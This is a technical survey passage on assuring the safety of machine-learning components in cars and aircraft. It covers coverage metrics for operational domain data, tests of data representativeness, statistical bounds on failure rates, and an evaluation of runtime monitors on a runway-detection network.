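Combinatorial coverage turns completeness into a number. Engineers list the factors that matter, such as the weather, and the values each factor can take. A $t$-way combination fixes the values of $t$ factors. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* (2023) gives the coverage of a data set $D$ as

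$$CC^t(D) = \frac{|D^t|}{|U^t|},$$

where $U^t$ contains all valid $t$-way combinations and $D^t$ contains those that occur in the data.

Take three factors: weather (clear, rain, fog), light (day, night) and road (dry, wet). The data consist of four scenes: clear-day-dry, rain-night-wet, fog-day-wet and clear-night-dry. Every single value occurs, so one-way coverage is 100%. The pairs look worse:

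| Factors | Possible pairs | Covered | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather and light | 6 | 4 | rain-day, fog-night |
| Weather and road | 6 | 3 | clear-wet, rain-dry, fog-dry |
| Light and road | 4 | 4 | none |

The scenes cover 11 of 16 pairs (69%) but only 4 of 12 triples (33%). Even full coverage of pairs can leave dangerous gaps. For example, the six scenes clear-day-wet, clear-night-dry, rain-day-dry, rain-night-wet, fog-day-wet and fog-night-dry cover all 16 pairs but don't include a foggy night on a wet road.

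Engineers settle for covering pairs of values because the number of full combinations grows quickly with the number of factors. Ten factors with three values each have 405 pairs of values but 59,049 full combinations.

Coverage also depends on which combinations count as valid. Rain on a dry road, for example, hardly ever occurs. If the engineers exclude it, 15 pairs and 10 triples remain, and pair coverage rises to 73% and triple coverage to 40% without any new data. Every such exclusion needs a justification.

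A related measure compares two data sets. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues, in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, adapted combinatorial coverage for this purpose. For training data $A$ and test or operational data $B$, it is the share of combinations in $B$ that are absent from $A$:

$$SDCC^t(B, A) = \frac{|B^t \setminus A^t|}{|B^t|}.$$

Suppose a car trained on the original four scenes drives on a wet road on a foggy night. One of the three pairs of conditions in that scene is new, so the two-way value is 1/3. The combination of all three is also new, so the three-way value is 1. Two sets can have a value of 0 and still be independent, because they can contain the same combinations of conditions in different recordings.

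In ordinary software, one test containing a failing combination is usually enough to expose the fault. For machine learning, Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue that coverage should account for how often each combination occurs, because models learn from repetition and a single example may have no influence on the trained model.

### Completeness of the collision-avoidance data

Most quantities in an aviation ODD are continuous, so engineers divide each range into bins and count combinations of bins. Under objective DM-08 of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) guidance, the test data must cover the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness", but EASA doesn't specify what level is necessary. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) presents a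 procedure for the completeness requirement and applies it to 1.97 million rows of data from simulated VCAS encounters.

They divided the relative altitude into 100 bins, each aircraft's vertical speed into 32, and the time to the closest approach into 60. With nine possible previous advisories, that makes about 55 million combinations. They then reduced this to 192,000 by putting all previous advisories into a single bin and doing the same with the intruder's vertical speed, which their simulations held constant.

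Two constraints removed 60% of these. One excludes encounters in which the aircraft are too far apart to come within 100 feet vertically in the time left. At a maximum vertical speed of 3,200 feet per minute, or 53.3 feet per second, the largest relevant altitude difference in feet, $\tau$ seconds before the closest approach, is

$$h_{\max}(\tau) = \min(1500,\; 100 + 53.3\,\tau).$$

Ten seconds before the closest approach, this is 633 feet. It would be 1,167 feet if the intruder could also climb or descend at the maximum rate. The other constraint excludes encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically.

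The data contained 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations, or 3.4%. The constraints exclude combinations that are harmless or impossible, and the data contained 2,001 of the remaining 76,416, or 2.6%. More than two thirds of the combinations covered were therefore excluded ones. The low figures are unsurprising, because nobody had designed the original simulations to cover the ODD. The list of 74,415 missing combinations is more useful than the percentages, because engineers can turn it into new scenarios.

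How the study reduced 55 million combinations to 76,416 matters as much as the coverage percentage. In VCAS, the previous advisory determines which of nine networks runs, yet a combination counts as covered even if the data exercise only one of them. Excluding aircraft that are moving apart is also questionable, because they continue to move apart only if the network gives a sensible advisory. An advisory to climb towards an intruder overhead would bring them together, and a test that leaves out these encounters cannot find that error. A single row of data is also enough to cover a combination, even if the advisory in that row is wrong. Stefani and colleagues call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety.

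### Coverage as geometry

Bins become impractical as parameters are added. Ten parameters with ten bins each have ten billion combinations, so a million rows can cover at most 0.01% of them. Some researchers therefore treat each row as a point in space and measure how much of the ODD the points cover.

The simplest such shape is the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains every point. In two dimensions, it is what a rubber band around the points would enclose. Four points at the corners of a square give 100% coverage of the square even though its inside is empty, and adding points there doesn't change the result. With many parameters, the measure becomes too strict instead, because filling a box with 20 parameters requires data at all $2^{20}$ corners, about a million extreme combinations.

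Another method draws a ball, or hypersphere, of fixed radius around each point and measures the volume of the balls. The result depends heavily on the radius and can exceed 100%, for instance when balls extend outside the ODD. A ball also fills less of the box around it as dimensions are added. A circle that touches all four sides of a square fills 79% of it, while a ten-dimensional ball that touches every side of its box fills 0.25%.

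Density-based methods place a smooth bump on each data point and add the bumps up. Low totals show regions where data are sparse, which hulls and sets of balls don't show well. However, the analyst has to choose the width of the bumps, and the amount of data needed for a reliable estimate rises steeply with the number of parameters.

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, use bumps of this kind to derive the ODD itself from recorded data. Each recorded point $x_i$ gets a bump $\alpha_i(x)$ with a height between 0 and 1, and the method combines them as

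$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_i \bigl(1 - \alpha_i(x)\bigr).$$

If one recorded point contributes 0.6 at $x$ and another 0.5, then $\alpha(x) = 1 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$. A condition belongs to the ODD if $\alpha(x)$ reaches a threshold. The method sets this threshold from held-out data so that it wrongly excludes at most a chosen share of similar conditions. The method calculates the width of the bumps from the distances between neighbouring points, and narrows the bumps near any conditions that engineers know lie outside the ODD.

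In a test with a deliberately excluded region of the VCAS data, a convex hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of the points in that region. The new method accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% when given examples of excluded points. On the full VCAS and HCAS data, more than 99% of the conditions it accepted belonged to the known ODD. But it accepted only 59% of the VCAS domain and 46% of the HCAS domain, as measured on the validation points, because the recorded flights did not cover the rest. The method also performed poorly on a synthetic five-dimensional domain with few data. At a fixed threshold, the overlap between the derived and true domains (where 1 is a perfect match) was at most 0.03 with the standard bump width and up to 0.59 with another.

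An ODD derived this way shows where data are dense, not where operation is safe, so it includes dangerous conditions that occur in the recordings. Because the ODD is built to fit the data, the same data cannot be used as evidence that they cover it. Christensen and colleagues intend the method to support expert definitions, not replace them.

### Comparing the data with expected use

EASA's objective DM-07 includes a check of representativeness, in which developers should show that the data follow the distribution prescribed for the ODD. The guidance mentions statistical tests for this, such as chi-squared. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) tried this on simulated HCAS and VCAS data in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*.

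The first step is to choose a target distribution for each parameter. In their procedure, the preferred source is data from real operation, followed by data from reference simulations, an assumption based on physics, and finally expert knowledge. For this demonstration they relied on experts and engineering assumptions. They assumed a normal (bell-shaped) distribution for the relative altitude and the aircraft's own vertical speed in VCAS, and a uniform distribution for everything else. For example, time to the closest approach should be uniform because a simulation that records two approaching aircraft at fixed intervals produces about as many rows at 40 seconds as at 10.

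Let $p_i$ be the target share of bin $i$, $q_i$ the share in the data and $n$ the number of rows. The chi-squared statistic is

$$\chi^2 = n \sum_i \frac{(q_i - p_i)^2}{p_i}.$$

A large value means that data drawn from the target distribution would rarely deviate this much. The factor $n$ makes the test unusable for large data sets. Suppose the target is 50% day and 50% night and the data contain 50.1% and 49.9%. With 10,000 rows, $\chi^2$ is 0.04, far below the usual limit of 3.84 for two bins. With 1.97 million rows it is 7.9, and the test rejects data that an engineer would accept. Stefani and colleagues saw this in VCAS, where the time to the closest approach was almost perfectly uniform but failed the test at every number of bins they tried. The test also assumes independent samples, and successive rows from one simulated flight are not independent.

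They therefore used two measures of the size of the deviation, neither of which grows with $n$. These are Cramér's V and the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n}}, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

Both are zero if the data match the target exactly. An empty bin would make $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ infinite, so the method gives such bins a share of one in a million. Lowering that share to one in a billion would raise the divergence by 0.69 if the empty bins should hold a tenth of the data.

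EASA prescribes no limits, so Stefani and colleagues proposed their own scale:

| Rating | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ | $V$ |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | below 0.05 | below 0.10 |
| Good | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| Moderate | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.30 |
| Poor | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.40 |
| Fail | 0.50 or more | 0.40 or more |

A parameter passes if every bin contains at least one row and both measures reach, for example, "good". The study reports these results:

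| Parameter | Target | Bins filled | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ | $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS: relative altitude | Normal | 89.7% | 1.038 | 0.168 |
| VCAS: own vertical speed | Normal | 64.4% | 1.551 | 0.236 |
| VCAS: time to closest approach | Uniform | 100% | 0.0002 | 0.0013 |
| HCAS: distance | Uniform | 100% | 0.024 | 0.021 |
| HCAS: direction of intruder | Uniform | 99.4% | 1.116 | 0.278 |
| HCAS: relative heading | Uniform | 95.3% | 1.160 | 0.556 |
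| HCAS: intruder's speed | Uniform | 100% | 0.044 | 0.020 |
| HCAS: time to closest approach | Uniform | 100% | 0.0019 | 0.0060 |

Four of the eight parameters pass. Relative altitude shows why filling the bins is not enough. The data fill nearly 90% of its bins, but most rows lie within 500 feet of zero, while the target spreads over 2,800 feet in each direction. The problem may be the target, since Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that realistic encounters concentrate at small altitude differences. The ODD was also adapted to the existing data in at least one case, giving the aircraft's own speed in HCAS as exactly 865 feet per second because the earlier simulations had never varied it.

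The published values of $V$ do not fit the published formula. For small deviations, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is approximately $V^2/2$, so a divergence of 0.024 for the HCAS distance implies a $V$ of about 0.22, ten times the reported value. The paper's discussion mentions an additional division by the degrees of freedom (the number of bins minus one), which would shrink $V$ by a factor of about ten for 100 bins. Under the printed formula, the distance and the intruder's speed would both be rated only "moderate", and only the two time parameters would pass. $V$ is also a weak cross-check on $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ when deviations are small, because each nearly determines the other.

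### What the thresholds let through

Suppose a car will do 80% of its driving by day and 20% by night, and the data contain 95% and 5%. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = 0.8 \ln\frac{0.80}{0.95} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.20}{0.05} \approx 0.14,$$

which rates as "good", although three quarters of the expected night data are missing. $V$ is 0.375, or "poor", so the rule that both measures must pass rejects this data set.

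The rule does not help with rarer conditions. If fog should make up 1% of the data but makes up only 0.1%, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is 0.014 and $V$ is 0.09. Both values rate as "excellent", and the fog bin is not empty, so the data pass. Both measures weight each deviation by how common the condition is, but the danger often comes from rare ones. Requiring the ratio $q_i/p_i$ to be at least, say, one half in every bin would catch both examples.

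The method also assesses each parameter separately. If half of all driving is at night and half is in rain, a dataset with equal numbers of clear nights and rainy days would match both targets exactly but contain no rainy nights. The data would fail the separate completeness check, but adding one picture of a rainy night would be enough to pass it.

Matching the expected proportions is not always the right aim. Developers may deliberately include more night scenes so that the model learns them better or testers can measure its night-time performance precisely. They then have to reweight the results to estimate the component's overall performance.

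### When nobody knows the true proportions

Each of these comparisons treats the target distribution as known. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues start from the more realistic position that developers have only a limited sample of real operation and some prior beliefs. They estimate the share of condition $k$ as

$$\hat\theta_k = \frac{n_0\, y_k + c_k}{n_0 + n},$$

where $c_k$ is how often the condition occurred in $n$ observations, $y_k$ is the share the experts expected, and $n_0$ is the weight of that expectation, in equivalent observations. Experts can rarely justify one value for $n_0$, so the method uses a range and reports the result as an interval.

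For example, suppose experts expect 30% of drives to be at night, their estimate is given the weight of 5 to 20 recorded drives, and 2 of 20 recorded drives took place at night. The combined estimate is then between 14% and 20%. If 20% of the test data are night scenes, the mismatch is between 0 and 6 percentage points, and the developers cannot tell whether the test data contain too many night scenes. With 200 night drives out of 2,000, the estimate narrows to between 10.0% and 10.2%, and the test data clearly contain too many. These intervals reflect only uncertainty about how much weight to give the experts. Sampling error adds more uncertainty, since 2 night drives out of 20 are compatible with a true share anywhere from about 1% to 32%.

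The method measures the mismatch across many conditions at once by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues demonstrated this on 1,600 artificial driving scenarios in 32 categories, with extra weight on bad weather, night and city roads. The distance was between 0.001 and 0.005, which they describe as highly representative. But the example appears to use the counts from the scenarios themselves as its observations of real operation. The distance grows almost exactly in proportion to the weight of the experts' expectation and would be zero without it. A close match was therefore guaranteed, and the method has not yet been shown to work on separate operational data.

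### Do better data metrics predict better models?

A data metric is useful as safety evidence only if it is connected to what the trained model does. Werner and colleagues cite two earlier studies, which both concluded that nobody can fully judge the quality of data without looking at the model trained on them.

Some experiments find a connection between coverage and performance. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Lanus, Lee and Freeman, 2024) describes a model that recognises aircraft in images taken from above. A version trained on images of Southern California did worse on Northern California, but a version trained on the north did not do worse on the south. This matched the difference in coverage, as the northern images contained 98% of the combinations found in the southern ones, while the southern images contained 88% of those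 in the northern ones. This is only one pair of regions, so the agreement could be a coincidence. In another experiment, retraining a model on a few images that filled gaps in coverage improved its accuracy more than retraining it on the same number of random images.

The connection also depends on the factor. Lanus and colleagues trained a model on RarePlanes, another collection of aircraft images, leaving out selected conditions, and then tested it on those conditions. They measured performance with the F1 score, which accounts for both missed objects and false detections. Coverage made a clear difference to the score for landscape type ($p = 0.0002$), hour of day ($p = 0.001$) and image resolution ($p = 0.02$). The evidence for a difference was weaker for season ($p = 0.06$) and absent for camera angle ($p = 0.37$). A coverage percentage that counts all factors equally would give a gap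 in camera angles the same weight as a gap in landscapes.

The frequencies of combinations are harder to interpret. In a 2025 pilot study with several classical learning algorithms, Lanus, Lee and colleagues found that an uneven distribution of combinations sometimes lowered performance and sometimes raised it. Adding data did not always remove the effect, and standard measures of which inputs matter most to a model did not predict it.

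The most direct test on driving gave a weak result. Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Learn?*, described scenes from nuPlan, a large collection of recorded drives, by nine patterns, such as "approaches an intersection" or "vehicle driving ahead". They gave each scene a competence score:

$$\text{competence} = \frac{\min(n, c)}{n} \times (1 - \text{complexity}),$$

where $c$ is how often the same set of patterns occurs in the training data and $n$ is the number of occurrences they consider sufficient. Complexity runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the variety of objects, the obstacles and the surrounding traffic.

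The researchers trained a network that plans the car's path on drives in Singapore and tested it in Boston. Scenes with higher competence scores tended to have smaller errors, but the correlations were only about −0.1, which accounts for about 1% of the variation in the errors. The planned path ended more than two metres from the real one in a larger share of scenes with mid-range scores than of scenes with the lowest scores. The score may leave out whatever makes a scene difficult, and the network may handle some unfamiliar scenes well.

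These experiments measured accuracy and path errors, not collisions or near misses. They support using coverage to find gaps and decide what data to collect next, but not treating a particular coverage percentage as a level of safety.

### Conditions that nobody listed

People choose the factors that define $U^t$ in the formula for combinatorial coverage. A condition outside their list counts in neither the numerator nor the denominator, so leaving it out of the data cannot lower coverage. Suppose a data set covers all 12 triples of weather, light and road, so its coverage is 100%, but every pedestrian in it is standing. If someone then adds a factor for posture with the values "standing" and "in a wheelchair", the same data set covers only 12 of the 24 four-factor combinations, or 50%.

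The other metrics also miss any factor that nobody listed. Convex hulls, balls and densities are computed only from recorded parameters, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ compares the shares of data in bins that somebody defined. Deriving the ODD from data does not solve this, because the recordings contain only the quantities that engineers decided to log. Lanus and colleagues mention a classifier that was meant to tell huskies from wolves but detected snow instead, because its data lacked huskies in snow. A coverage check would have found that gap only if someone had recorded the background as a factor. Measures of a network's internal activity do not need a list of factors, but the most common of them, neuron coverage, is a poor indicator of faults.

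Engineers can make the list longer with a hazard and operability study, one of the methods Abbaspour and colleagues recommend. Experts apply words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each part of the data requirements. For example, they apply "no" to "pedestrians at night" and consider what happens if there are none in the data. The method takes a lot of work and depends on the experts' imagination.

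Developers can also count the scenes that match none of their patterns. In the data that Braat and colleagues used, 1,618 of 72,480 scenes from Boston and 5,457 of 179,144 from Singapore matched none of the nine patterns. One unmatched scene showed the car in what appeared to be a car park, a setting the patterns did not include. Developers can use such scenes to decide which patterns to add. The count misses unlisted conditions in scenes that do match, such as a pedestrian in a wheelchair at an ordinary intersection.

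## Estimating failure rates from tests and from operation

Testers estimate how often a component will fail by running it on inputs drawn at random from its operational profile, which gives the probability of each input in real use, and counting the failures. Even a complete data set does not show this failure rate.

If the component fails on a random input with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ independent tests all pass is $(1-p)^n$. This chance equals 5% when

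$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

where 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. With any higher failure probability, a clean run of $n$ tests would be less than 5% likely. Engineers who see a clean run therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that $p$ is at most about $3/n$. After 3,000 clean tests the bound is 0.000998, or about one failure in 1,000.

This is enough for modest requirements. Checking SMIRK's limit of 7% missed pedestrians would take only 42 independent tests without a miss. But for a detector that processes ten images per second, one failure in 1,000 images means one failure every 100 seconds on average.

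The same calculation works for hours of operation. If failures occur at a constant rate $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of $T$ hours without one is $e^{-\lambda T}$, and the 95% upper bound on $\lambda$ is again about $3/T$. Aviation engineers commonly use a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, or 342,000 years. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft flying day and night would need about 34 years.

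A single failure raises the number of tests needed for a bound of one in 1,000 from 3,000 to about 4,700. Larger test sets allow more failures. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a component that recognises stop signs in Germany. It may miss at most 0.2% of them without giving a warning, and the developers want 99.99% confidence that it meets this limit. With 100,000 test images of stop signs, they need fewer than 149 misses. A component that missed exactly 0.2% would average 200 misses, but the test limit is lower because the developers want such high confidence. About 4,600 images with no misses would also be enough.

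### What the bound assumes

The calculation requires independent tests, but successive video images are not independent. A run of 3,000 images from 100 seconds of driving is closer to one test than to 3,000. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) mentions a belief among researchers that dependence between successive inputs matters little when failures are rare or absent, but adds that this needs further study.

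The tests must also follow the operational profile, so engineers measure how representative their data are. Suppose all 3,000 failure-free tests took place in daylight and the car does 20% of its driving at night. The tests give no information about night driving, so the only safe assumption is that the component always fails at night. The upper bound on the failure rate for all driving is therefore $0.8 \times 0.001 + 0.2 \times 1$, or about 20%.

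Kläs and colleagues treat use outside the ODD in the same way. The car may cross into France, or Germany may redesign its stop signs. If the component spends a share $p_{\text{out}}$ of its use outside the ODD, and tests support a failure probability of at most $p_{\text{test}}$ inside it, the overall bound is

$$p \le p_{\text{test}}\,(1 - p_{\text{out}}) + p_{\text{out}}.$$

With $p_{\text{out}} = 0.05\%$, the tests must support a limit of 0.15% instead of 0.2%. Nobody can measure $p_{\text{out}}$ by testing alone, so its estimate relies partly on expert judgement. Label errors tighten the requirement further. If 0.1% of the labels are wrong, and every wrong label might hide a miss, the developers in the original example can accept fewer than 64 misses instead of 149.

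Finally, the model must stay the same. Agogino and colleagues call a model static if its parameters and architecture do not change after training or in service. Developers may use data from service to train a replacement, but that is a new static model. Strictly speaking, its count of hours without failure starts at zero, even if the old model had reached three billion.

### Adding up failure rates cell by cell

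An ordinary test shows only whether the model is right at one point. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, present a method that also uses the model's behaviour around that point. It divides the input space into $m$ small cells and calculates the probability $\lambda$ that a classifier mislabels its next input:

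$$\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathrm{Op}_i\,\lambda_i.$$

$\mathrm{Op}_i$ is the probability that an input in real use falls into cell $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the share of inputs in that cell that the model gets wrong. If three cells have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1% and failure rates of 0.1%, 1% and 20%, the overall failure rate is 0.09% + 0.09% + 0.2% = 0.38%, and more than half of it comes from the rarest cell.

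The method has four steps:

1. Choose cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct label. The analyst finds this size from the smallest distance between two differently labelled examples in the data.
2. Estimate each $\mathrm{Op}_i$ from the density of the data, using the same kind of smooth bumps as density-based coverage measures.
3. Estimate each $\lambda_i$ by running the model on random inputs from the cell. A proof that the model is right throughout a cell would set its rate to zero.
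4. Add the products and calculate a margin for the uncertainty in the estimates.

Step 3 requires the correct label for each cell. If a cell contains labelled data, the method uses their label. If those labels differ, it assumes the worst case and sets $\lambda_i$ to 1. For an empty cell, it uses the label that the model gives most often there.

Dong and colleagues first tried this on points in a square, using each point's two coordinates as the only inputs. In the main example, they divided the square into a 250 by 250 grid of cells.

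| Data set | Error on test set | Average of $\lambda_i$ over all cells | Estimated $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

In the main example, $\lambda$ is higher than the plain average because the operational profile gives more weight to cells near the boundary between the classes, where inputs are most common and the model makes most of its mistakes.

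All three estimates are lower than the error on the test set, by a factor of almost ten for the sparse data. Dong and colleagues take this as a sign that the models are robust. Another likely cause is the treatment of empty cells. If the model gives the same wrong label everywhere in an empty cell, the method counts that label as correct and records no errors. Sparse data leave more cells empty, which would explain why the gap is widest there. The stated margins are also doubtful. For the main example, the paper lists a variance of 0.000004 and a 97.5% upper bound of 0.4899%, but its own formula gives a bound of about 0.88% for that variance. The lower figure is right only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation.

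Dividing the input space into cells is impractical for images. A picture of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and even splitting each pixel's range in two gives $2^{784}$ cells, about $10^{236}$. Dong and colleagues therefore trained a second network that compresses each digit into eight numbers and can rebuild a similar image from them. They estimated the operational profile in terms of these eight numbers, then sampled a limited number of images and tested random pixel changes to each one.

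This makes the calculation feasible but weakens the result, which covers only inputs close to images the developers already have. The random changes resemble sensor noise more than changes in lighting or viewpoint. The margin also ignores any error in the estimated profile. That is hard to justify for a camera on an underwater vehicle, where the method reduced 196,608 input values to eight. The profile is also only as accurate as the data used to estimate it, which developers often deliberately balance between classes for training.

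Dong and colleagues applied the method to the simulated underwater vehicle, which had to recognise six objects, and to a real ground robot that had to recognise five traffic signs. They compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which adds deliberately altered images to the training data. Adversarial training lowered the estimated failure rate of the underwater vehicle's model. On the ground robot, it reduced the detector's average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and the estimates suggested that it could make the robot less reliable overall. These failure rates cover only labelling errors, and exclude cases where the detector puts the box in the wrong place or recognises an object too late.

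### Starting from prior evidence

Nobody can run three billion clean hours before release, but Bayesian methods let engineers count other evidence too. The analyst states a prior, a probability distribution over possible values of $p$ that reflects what is known before the tests. The test results then shift probability toward the values of $p$ that make those results more likely. A prior proportional to $(1-p)^{999}$ is equivalent to 1,000 clean tests, so another 2,000 are enough for the bound that would otherwise take 3,000.

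The saving is real only if the prior is justified. Zhao and colleagues warn that even priors meant to express ignorance, such as one that gives every value of $p$ the same weight, can make the result dangerously optimistic when failures are rare or absent. They recommend conservative Bayesian inference, in which the analyst makes only a limited claim, such as "we are 90% confident that $p$ is at most one in 10,000". Of all the priors that agree with this claim, the analyst then uses the one that gives the worst result.

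Suppose engineers make exactly this claim and want to know the chance that the next 1,000 uses will all be free of failure. At a failure probability of one in 10,000, that chance is 90.5%. Before any tests, the worst case is that the component always fails if the claim is wrong, so the guaranteed chance is 0.9 × 90.5%, or 81%. After 1,000 clean tests, the component cannot be one that always fails. The worst remaining prior puts the other 10% of the probability at a failure rate of about eight in 10,000, and the guaranteed chance rises to 88%. After 10,000 clean tests it is 90%. More testing can never raise it above 90.5%, because even if the claim is true, the method assumes the highest failure probability the claim allows, one in 10,000.

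The engineers still have to justify the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest using evidence from the whole development process, such as robustness proofs and theoretical limits on how much worse a model can do on new data. They assume independent tests, an unchanged model and a constant operational profile. They describe changes in the profile as a major challenge for any argument from field experience.

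### Separate estimates for each situation

Developers can collect much more evidence in shadow mode, in which the component runs in a real vehicle on real inputs but does not affect the driving, so its mistakes endanger nobody. The developers still need a way to check each output, such as labelling the data later or comparing the output with other sensors.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose a method for using such records. Because an average can mask weak conditions, CUBICS divides the ODD into situations, which are combinations of values such as "foggy" and "dawn or dusk", and updates a separate estimate for each. If the component was right $r$ times and wrong $s$ times in a situation, the estimated probability of a right output and the uncertainty are

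$$E = \frac{r+1}{r+s+2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}.$$

With no data, $E$ is 0.5 and $u$ is 1. Sometimes the vehicle cannot identify its situation with certainty. If it assigns a probability of 80% to fog and 20% to clear air, a failure adds 0.8 to the count for fog and 0.2 to the count for clear air. CUBICS then weights the estimates by how often each situation occurs to get one figure for the whole component.

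Herd and colleagues first simulated 5,000 uses of a component in eight combinations of rain, wind and time of day, each with a known failure rate. The estimates approached the true rates but remained less certain for rare situations. They then tested a detector, YOLOv12, on labelled images from BDD100K, a large collection of driving scenes. The numbers below therefore come from an ordinary test set, and the method has not yet been shown to work on a fleet in shadow mode.

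| Situation | People found | People missed | $E$ | $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

The share of people found is much lower in fog at dawn or dusk than overall. With 22 people, the true share in that situation could be from about 10% to 44%, which is still clearly below 65%. This range assumes that the 22 people are independent cases. If they appeared in only a few images, the evidence is weaker than the range suggests.

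Weighting the situations by their frequency in the data gives the same overall estimate of 65.3%, but with 21 times the uncertainty of the simple count. The extra uncertainty comes from situations with few data and from not knowing exactly how often each situation occurs. The starting assumption also matters where data are few. Changing it from pessimistic to optimistic moved the estimate for fog at dawn or dusk from 21.7% to 28.3%, but hardly changed the estimate for clear days. Assigning results to the wrong situation can distort the estimates more. When the researchers assigned some of the clear-day results to fog, the estimate for fog became too favourable.

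The number of situations grows as quickly as in combinatorial coverage. With ten factors of three values each, 3,000 failure-free tests in every situation would require 177 million tests in total. CUBICS also gives old and new evidence the same weight, so its estimate responds slowly if performance deteriorates. It counts a missed pedestrian right in front of the car the same as one far away, and it gives no estimate for situations that nobody defined.

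### Monitors that watch the component in use

A failure rate summarizes many uses, whereas a runtime monitor has to assess each output as it arrives. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors by what they check.

Some monitors check whether the system is still within its operational design domain (ODD), usually with simple rules about measured quantities such as position or speed. Engineers can verify these rules like ordinary software.

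Others look for inputs that differ from the training data. One approach compares a property of each image, such as brightness, with its range in the training images. Another measures the statistical distance between a group of recent inputs and the training data. Kläs and colleagues cite SafeML, a tool that does this. Because it needs a group of inputs, this approach is better suited to detecting gradual changes such as nightfall than a single strange image.

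Other monitors check the model's internal values or its outputs. Some flag internal values outside the range seen during correct predictions in training. Others estimate uncertainty, for instance by measuring how much the outputs of several networks trained for the same task differ. The simplest monitor rejects any output with a low confidence score, so it misses wrong outputs with high scores.

An alarm is useful only if the system can respond safely. Kläs and colleagues list several responses: switching to a less capable but proven algorithm, slowing down, asking the driver to take over, or stopping in a safe place. In the version Zhao and colleagues describe, a simpler classifier takes over whenever the main one has low confidence. The simpler classifier can be a network small enough to verify formally. It helps only on inputs it can classify correctly, and Zhao and colleagues note that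 a hard input is likely to make both channels of a duplicated system fail.

### How often monitors catch real errors

A monitor can fail by accepting a wrong output from the component (a missed alarm) or by rejecting a correct one (a false alarm). *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) defines three related measures for the whole system. The safety gain is the danger that the monitor removes, the residual hazard is the danger that remains because of missed alarms, and the availability cost is the performance lost through false alarms.

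Dario and colleagues applied these measures to a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They trained it on images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 others. They counted an image as an error if the network's box overlapped too little with the true one, or if the network reported a runway that was not there. One monitor checked the aircraft's position and orientation against the ODD, a second compared four image properties, including brightness and colour saturation, with the training images, and a third checked values from the network's last layer before the output. The first three columns of figures give shares of all images, and the last column is calculated from them.

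| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar images | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Internal values | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught 48% of the errors. But they rejected 41% of all images, and rejecting 41% at random would have caught 41% of the errors. The network still got 17.7% of the images that passed all three monitors wrong, compared with 20.2% without any monitor. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the ODD monitor, which is supposed to reject images from outside the ODD even when the network gets them right. Dario and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the monitors reduce availability too much for use in safety-critical systems.

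The monitor for unfamiliar images did better on images that the researchers had degraded. In the thickest fog, it caught 96% of the errors but also rejected most of the correct results, which made up two thirds of all images. With moderate frosted-glass blur, it caught only 16% of the errors. The monitor of internal values was weakest where the network did worst. Under the strongest noise, the network failed on 82% of images, and the monitor caught 6% of those failures.

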